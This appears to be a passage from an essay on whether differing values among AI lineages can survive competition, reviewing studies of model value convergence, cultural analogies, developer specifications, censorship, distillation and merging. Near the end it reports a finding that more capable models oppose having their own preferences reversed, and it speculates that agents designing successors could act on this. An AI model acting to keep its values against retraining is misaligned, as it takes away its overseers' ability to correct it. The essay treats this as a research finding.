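This is a strong criticism of stories about particular values. If the rats stop making art, Alexander can say that it reduced their fitness too much. If they continue, Millidge can say that it attracted mates, and Hanson can say that selection was too weak to remove it. None of them would have predicted anything. But Bagg's criticism doesn't affect the arithmetic of selection. A trait that lowers fitness by 1% a generation will decline in a large population if nothing offsets the loss. The difficulty is measuring that loss before we know the result.

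Bagg does think that Darwinian reasoning has lessons for ethics. We can't infer from a practice's spread that it benefits society, or even the people who follow it. Persuading individuals to give up such a practice won't stop it, because somebody else will eventually take it up. If hierarchical states with advanced weapons win wars, one ruler's restraint can at most delay their spread. Bagg recommends changing the conditions that reward a harmful practice. A law against child labour does this by binding every factory owner, so that rivals can't undercut a humane one by employing children.

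## Whether AI systems meet the conditions for variety

Whether differing values survive competition depends on conditions such as how different the competitors are at the start and whether a rare type can grow. Researchers have measured some of these conditions in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Most studies test one model at a time with questionnaires or dilemmas, so they describe the tendencies it acquired in training. Other studies have copies of a model play people from assigned countries, which shows how well the model can imitate variety but not how it would behave by default. Very little research covers AI agents that compete for resources and multiply when they win, although the insurance argument is mainly about them.

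### Different starting points

In Axelrod's model, cultural differences last only if there are enough of them at the start. Human cultures developed apart for a long time before they met, but AI lineages start out much more alike because their developers train them on much the same text from the internet, including some that other models wrote.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between pairs of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They used these choices to estimate how much each model valued each of 500 outcomes. The better two models did on a test of general knowledge, the more similar their valuations were. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training text is the cause but did not test this.

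More capable models also answer more consistently, which would make them look more alike even if their values had not changed. Suppose two models have identical values, but half of the variation in each model's answers is random. Their answers will correlate at only 0.5. If the random part shrinks to a tenth, the correlation rises to 0.9 with no change in their values. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that making a model ten times larger brought its moral judgments about 21% closer to people's. This could be because large models converge on one set of values or because they are more consistent, and the study leaves open which. Capable models are therefore alike now, but their values may not have become more alike.

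Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, found an even closer match between models' values. They collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had two language models write possible responses, each expressing one of ten basic values, such as security, achievement or benevolence. Five American and five Chinese models then chose among these responses. A model's profile was the share of its choices that went to each value. The profiles of every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or 1.00. Among 47 Americans who answered a sample of the questions, the correlation between two people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

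The contrast is probably smaller than those figures suggest. Each human profile is based on about 107 answers, so chance moves a typical share by about 3 percentage points, whereas most of the models answered 15,000 questions five times. Two models can also have identical profiles but disagree about particular cases, for example if one puts security first in questions about money and benevolence first in questions about family, and the other does the reverse.

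The models' average profile also correlated at 0.99 with the people's average profile. The models had apparently learned what people choose on average and lost most of the spread around it. That loss matters a great deal to the insurance argument. In Forethought's example, only one person in 10,000 would support the correct values, so a dozen systems that all resemble the average person would be very unlikely to include one that supports them.

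*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people from both countries. On 19 World Values Survey questions about whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia are justifiable, both groups of models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the American models were closer to Americans than to Chinese people by about 0.32, and the Chinese models by about 0.29. Countries' values have diverged most on questions like these, so the models are on the same side of one of the widest disagreements among people. This comparison excludes five models that refused to answer some questions. The models were also closer to Americans on a second questionnaire, about moral intuitions, but it separates the two populations poorly, since the average Chinese answers were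 slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people.

Models also cluster in their political views. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a questionnaire for Swiss parliamentary candidates and compared their answers with those of 184 elected members. The leading models from 19 families agreed with one another 92.3% on average, compared with 88.6% for politicians of the same party. That means two models typically differed by about 28 points, and two party colleagues by about 34, on the questionnaire's scale from 0 (no) to 100 (yes). Neither a model's country of origin nor whether its developer had released it openly predicted its position.

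Researchers disagree about which stage of training makes models alike. Mazeika and colleagues blame the text that models learn from first. Barmettler thinks the more likely cause is the later stage, in which companies train models to give answers that people rate highly, because other research has found that models start near the political centre and move left during that stage. Barmettler adds that Chinese and Western models agree with each other even though their developers chose the text separately. Their agreement is weak evidence against Mazeika and colleagues' explanation because the two sets of text may overlap heavily. The answer matters for variety because developers can change the later stage fairly easily but have no easy substitute for internet text.

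### Similar answers to open-ended requests

Different models give similar answers even when no value is at stake. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They compared the answers using embeddings, lists of numbers that a program assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. The average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 for 79% of requests. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models may share data sources or have learned from each other's output, but did not establish the cause.

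*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these scores look high only because Jiang and colleagues compared them with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which are usually about 0.1. (The revised version of Jiang and colleagues' paper calls this only a guide to the scale.) The comparison is poor because two answers to the same request share a topic and a style even if they express different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues looked only at pairs of answers with different ideas, the median similarity was still about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of the original experiments. The models were therefore repeating themselves, but much less than the raw scores imply.

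Schaeffer and colleagues also used a language model to sort the metaphors by content. About 80% of the answers compared time to a river. Among answers that offered only one comparison, the effective number of comparisons (at q = 1) was 1.86. That is very little variety, but people might not do much better, because the river is one of the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small trial with human writers but did not use the results, because they suspected AI had written most of the answers.

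This evidence is indirect, because a metaphor for time is not a value. In the same "hivemind" research, Jiang and colleagues also examined reward models, which are programs that score answers during training in place of human raters. They had 25 people rate each answer and found that the reward models' scores matched human ratings less well when several answers were about equally good or when people disagreed. A developer that relies on such scores may train its model to prefer one of several answers that people like equally. If other developers use similar scores, their models will learn the same preference.

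### Where models disagree

Models that rank values alike can still act differently when two values conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) compares how 12 models responded to more than 300,000 AI-written requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve its IT costs. At least two models differed significantly on over 220,000 requests, and most models diverged on over 70,000. Anthropic's Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, while Google's Gemini emphasized emotional depth, and models from OpenAI and xAI emphasized efficiency. Because the researchers designed the requests to cause disagreement, these counts don't show how often models differ in ordinary use.

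The differences do not always depend on company or country. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) made eight models choose repeatedly between values. Four ranked universalism (concern for all people and for nature) first, and four ranked security first. Each group included a model from Google and one from a Chinese developer. But all eight models ranked both values in their top three, so they differ in how they order values they broadly share.

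Barmettler found larger differences when models had to make decisions instead of endorsing principles. Eight leading models voted on 48 Swiss referendums held between 2021 and 2026, after reading a short official summary in each of the country's four languages. The table gives some of the results:

| Model | Yes votes in German | Yes votes in Romansh | Same answer in all four languages |
|---|---|---|---|
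| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 46% | 98% |
| Claude | 50% | 48% | 94% |
| Qwen | 45% | 46% | 83% |
| Grok | 6% | 13% | 83% |
| DeepSeek | 54% | 58% | 81% |
| Command A | 50% | 54% | 77% |
| Llama | 65% | 58% | 58% |
| Mistral | 17% | 82% | 50% |

Grok and Llama must have voted differently on more than half of the proposals in German. Grok and Mistral rejected most proposals in that language, from both left and right, which suggests a bias against change more than a political position. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which parties it agreed with in the referendums. A questionnaire can therefore make models look more uniform than they are in practice.

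But these differences probably do not all reflect different values. Mistral mostly voted no in German and yes in Romansh on the same proposals, though it refused to answer 42% of the time in Romansh, which makes the Romansh result less reliable. Such variety is poor insurance because it depends on how a question is worded rather than on a lasting commitment.

### What happens when agents interact

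Contact did not always make people alike. Languages that bordered many others were less endangered than average, and countries' values moved apart while trade and travel grew. Experiments so far suggest that AI agents influence one another more easily than people do.

*Beyond Alignment* (2026) had AI agents answer World Values Survey questions as typical citizens of assigned countries. The study covers 19 cultures and 18 models, and scores a group's diversity by how much its members' answers differ. Human societies scored 44.07, while the most diverse group of agents running on a single model scored 36.12. Choosing other countries helped little. The researchers tested all 11,628 possible groups of five countries with three of the newest models, and the most diverse group for each model scored only 29.2 to 35.5. The gap between agents and people grew as the researchers added more agents.

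Mixing models within a group narrowed the gap but did not close it. Mixed groups may not represent the cultures any better, because diversity was largely unrelated to how accurately each agent imitated its country. If two models misrepresent Nigeria and Brazil in different ways, their errors can raise the diversity score. The human figure is also not fully comparable with the others, because it uses each country's majority answer, whereas each agent gives a single response.

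The researchers then showed each agent the others' answers and asked it the same question again. Every group of agents became less diverse, by 1.27 points on average, although a well-known theory in social psychology suggests that meeting outsiders can make people more attached to their own group. Some groups kept losing diversity over five rounds, and none returned to its original level. The agents also became slightly better at imitating their assigned countries, so testing each agent alone would not have revealed the loss.

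The average loss is small compared with the gap of about 8 points between people and the best single-model group. The agents also had no reason to keep their original answers. A Catholic parent who meets Protestants still wants their children to be Catholic, but an agent playing a Mexican loses nothing by adopting a New Zealander's answer. The experiment shows that variety is easily lost when agents only imitate different people, but it is weaker evidence about agents that act on their own values.

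Another experiment studied conventions, which become more useful as more agents adopt them. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), Ashery and colleagues repeatedly paired agents and had each pair try to choose the same name for something. Each agent remembered only its own recent meetings. Whole populations settled on a single name without anyone organizing it. Agents that showed no preference when tested alone could develop a strong collective preference for one name as their memories diverged.

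This is positive frequency dependence, as with languages. But the names had no meaning and the agents were rewarded only for matching, so an agent whose values conflicted with the popular convention might behave differently. The result matters most for norms that work only if others share them, such as rules for keeping agreements. Testing models one at a time, as most of the studies above do, may not show which of those norms a population will adopt.

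### Published values and outside pressure

Organizations became alike partly because they copied each other, hired people with the same training and obeyed the same authorities. AI developers are exposed to all three influences. People who move between companies take methods and ideas with them, and John Schulman, who helped test models on conflicting values, has worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab.

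Some developers publish documents that take different approaches to describing how their models should behave. In its constitution of January 2026, Anthropic explains its reasoning at length and aims for Claude to hold good values as its own. OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on a chain of command, in which the company's rules override instructions from businesses that build on its models, and those instructions override the user's. It also forbids models to pursue goals of their own. Microsoft's draft code of conduct, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task.

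The three documents have more in common about power, just as company laws were more alike in who holds power than in what a company is for. Each tells the model not to resist legitimate human correction or shutdown, and Anthropic gives this priority even over the rest of Claude's ethics. This has a clear benefit, since people can correct a model whose values turn out to be bad, but it also means that a lineage's distinctive values last only as long as its developer wants to keep them.

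The documents are also an imperfect guide to how models behave. Zhang and colleagues tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own specification. In a random sample of requests that forced a choice between values, all five followed the specification 76% of the time. On requests where the models disagreed strongly, all five followed it only 18% of the time, and all five violated it 5% of the time, often because principles in the document conflicted. The three models that judged compliance agreed only about 70% of the time. Two companies could publish the same document and still produce models that behave differently.

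Customers may also make models more alike. Businesses compare suppliers on price, reliability and skill, so a developer would lose customers if its model's values made it noticeably worse at the work. Values that customers don't notice could persist, and some customers might pay for a model with an unusual character. These studies don't measure how large either effect is.

The evidence on the effects of law is better. Haslett and colleagues report that China has required models developed there to embody socialist values since 2023, yet those models still answered questions about divorce and euthanasia more like Americans than like Chinese people. The effect is clearer on topics that the government watches closely. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) found that Chinese models refused to answer 145 political questions much more often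 than foreign models did, and gave more inaccurate answers. The gap shrank on less sensitive questions, so differences in technology or markets can't fully explain it. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison does not prove that regulation caused the refusals. Still, the models resemble governments that adopt the constitution others expect of them and change little else.

### National and custom models

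A national market can be a niche for AI models. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures and judged how favourable each description was. This method is closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire because the prompts gave no sign of being a test of opinions. The assessments differed clearly between Arab, Chinese, Russian and Western models, and they also differed among models from different American developers.

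In a preprint, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) compared American models answering in English with Chinese models answering in Chinese. The American models were much more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the figures the Chinese models favoured were mostly communist or Russian leaders. Yet Chinese and American models give similar answers about divorce, so national differences seem to be largest on subjects that matter to a country's government and much smaller on private morality.

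Models may also adapt to a home audience by leaving things out. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, tested 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia in six languages. All of them censored some information about political figures by refusing to answer or omitting important facts, mostly in ways suited to the developer's domestic audience. But this censorship doesn't necessarily mean that the models have different values.

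Developers can deliberately make a model more distinctive. Teuken, a German model whose developers wanted it to reflect European values better, was an outlier in Buyl and colleagues' data when it answered in French or Spanish. Many developers also release open weights, the numbers that define a trained model, so anyone can run and retrain a copy. This greatly lowers the cost of creating a model with unusual values. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias and affected its choices in new situations.

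Instructions alone have a weaker effect. In Haslett and colleagues' study, telling models they were Chinese, or questioning them in Chinese, made them resemble Americans only slightly less. Huang and colleagues told models either to pick the response that best expressed a given value or to act as a person who held that value. The models were less accurate when acting as that person, by up to 6.6 percentage points for Gemini.

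Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied metaphors by asking models for originality. In their best prompt, they told each model to write as a poet known for startling imagery. This raised one measure of diversity by 66% within models but by only 26% between them, and it did not significantly increase the number of distinct ideas. Custom instructions may thus give users more variety without making the lineages very different from one another.

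### Translation and the pull of a common language

Many small languages lost speakers because a larger one was more useful. Machine translation weakens the incentive to switch. If Quechua speakers can deal with a bank or a hospital through a translating phone, they have less need to raise their children in Spanish. The incentive is weaker still among AI systems, since a single model already uses many languages and can switch between them very easily. Two AI lineages could therefore cooperate without adopting a common language.

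Language differences helped protect variety, for example by shielding local musicians from foreign stars. But a foreign AI model can already work in the local language of most markets, so a country whose language once gave its own developers an advantage may end up relying on a few foreign systems. Translation thus reduces the pressure to give up a language but removes part of the barrier around whatever values its speakers share.

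Some variety still exists within individual models because their answers depend on the language of the question. Buyl and colleagues found that models were more favourable to pro-China figures when answering in Chinese than in English. This variety may not last. GPT-5.4 and Claude gave the same answer in all four Swiss languages on at least 94% of the referendums, and developers have good reason to make other models similarly consistent across languages because users generally want consistency.

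### Copying, retraining and merging

People pass on their values imperfectly. In the American data on religion, 92% of children with two Protestant parents were Protestant themselves. If every generation passed on the faith at that rate and nobody returned to it, only 43% of family lines would still be Protestant after ten generations. An AI system can copy itself exactly, so its thousandth copy has the same values as the first. In principle, AI values could therefore last far longer than human values without being taught.

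Developers replace their models every few months, and a new version is not an exact copy of the old one. Even related models differ. Zhang and colleagues identified 9,245 distinct requests on which Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet disagreed strongly, and 21,953 for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Barmettler compared 12 pairs of older and newer models and found that six had moved in one political direction and six in the other. That shows no sign of a common trend, though a sample this small could easily miss one.

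A developer can also change every copy at once. The old version doesn't survive retraining the way Christianity survived in secret in Japan, because users can reach only the new version. Models with open weights are an exception, because the developer can't take back copies that people have downloaded, and anyone with suitable computers can run them unchanged decades later.

Stored weights could preserve unpopular values very cheaply, much as religious texts preserved Hebrew until people wanted to speak it again. But a stored model has no influence, and it will soon be much less capable than its successors. It could help a society that realizes it was wrong to abandon those values and still has the power to restore them, but it would do little good if the AI systems in charge did not identify this as a mistake.

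The Soviet Union bought American machinery without taking on American values, but an AI developer may also find it harder to copy another system's abilities without copying its values. In distillation, a developer acquires an existing model's abilities cheaply by training a new model on its output. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Naseh and colleagues that the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 model carried over to models distilled from it. A company that wanted only R1's reasoning ability could therefore also end up with its censorship of certain political subjects.

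Training on other models' output could slowly erase the differences between lineages even if no developer intended it. Suppose that each new version takes 90% of its values from its predecessor and 10% from the average of all lineages. The differences then shrink by a tenth with each version and halve in about seven versions, which takes less than two years if a new version comes out every three months. But if developers also add one point of deliberate difference between their models each time, the gap settles at ten points, because it then loses one point per version and gains one back. Variety can therefore survive steady mixing if something keeps renewing it, as happens with languages that keep changing.

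Developers can also merge models by averaging their weights. A child raised by parents of two religions usually ends up with one of them or neither, but a merged model may blend the tendencies of the models it came from. Merging works best between models derived from the same base model, so for now it mostly threatens variety among those models. Millidge's worry about merging minds concerns much more capable systems.

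### Agents that compete for resources

None of the models in these studies faced consequences for the values they expressed, so a chatbot's preference for universalism over security on a questionnaire does not show whether that preference would survive competition. Stated values also predict choices poorly. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.32 between the values models professed in a standard questionnaire and the values they chose in the advice scenarios, which were themselves hypothetical. The correlation for people was only slightly higher, at 0.41.

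AI systems' preference for keeping their own values is their closest parallel to parents' wish for children who share theirs. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare ordinary outcomes with futures in which the models' own preferences had reversed. The more capable models were more opposed to such reversals, particularly for preferences they held strongly. This has little effect on variety at present because people decide how to train the next model, but agents that designed their own successors could act on the preference. Even then, it would preserve variety only if the agents started with different values, and present models mostly start with similar ones.

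Competition would protect rare values only if being rare gave them an advantage. Developers of unusual models might have such an advantage if customers tired of similar assistants, but the studies above do not test for this. An experiment could test for it by giving agents with different values a budget and letting those that earn more make more copies of themselves. Some runs would start with half of the agents holding a particular value, and others with only a few holding it. If the value spread when it was rare and declined when it was common, competition would be protecting variety.
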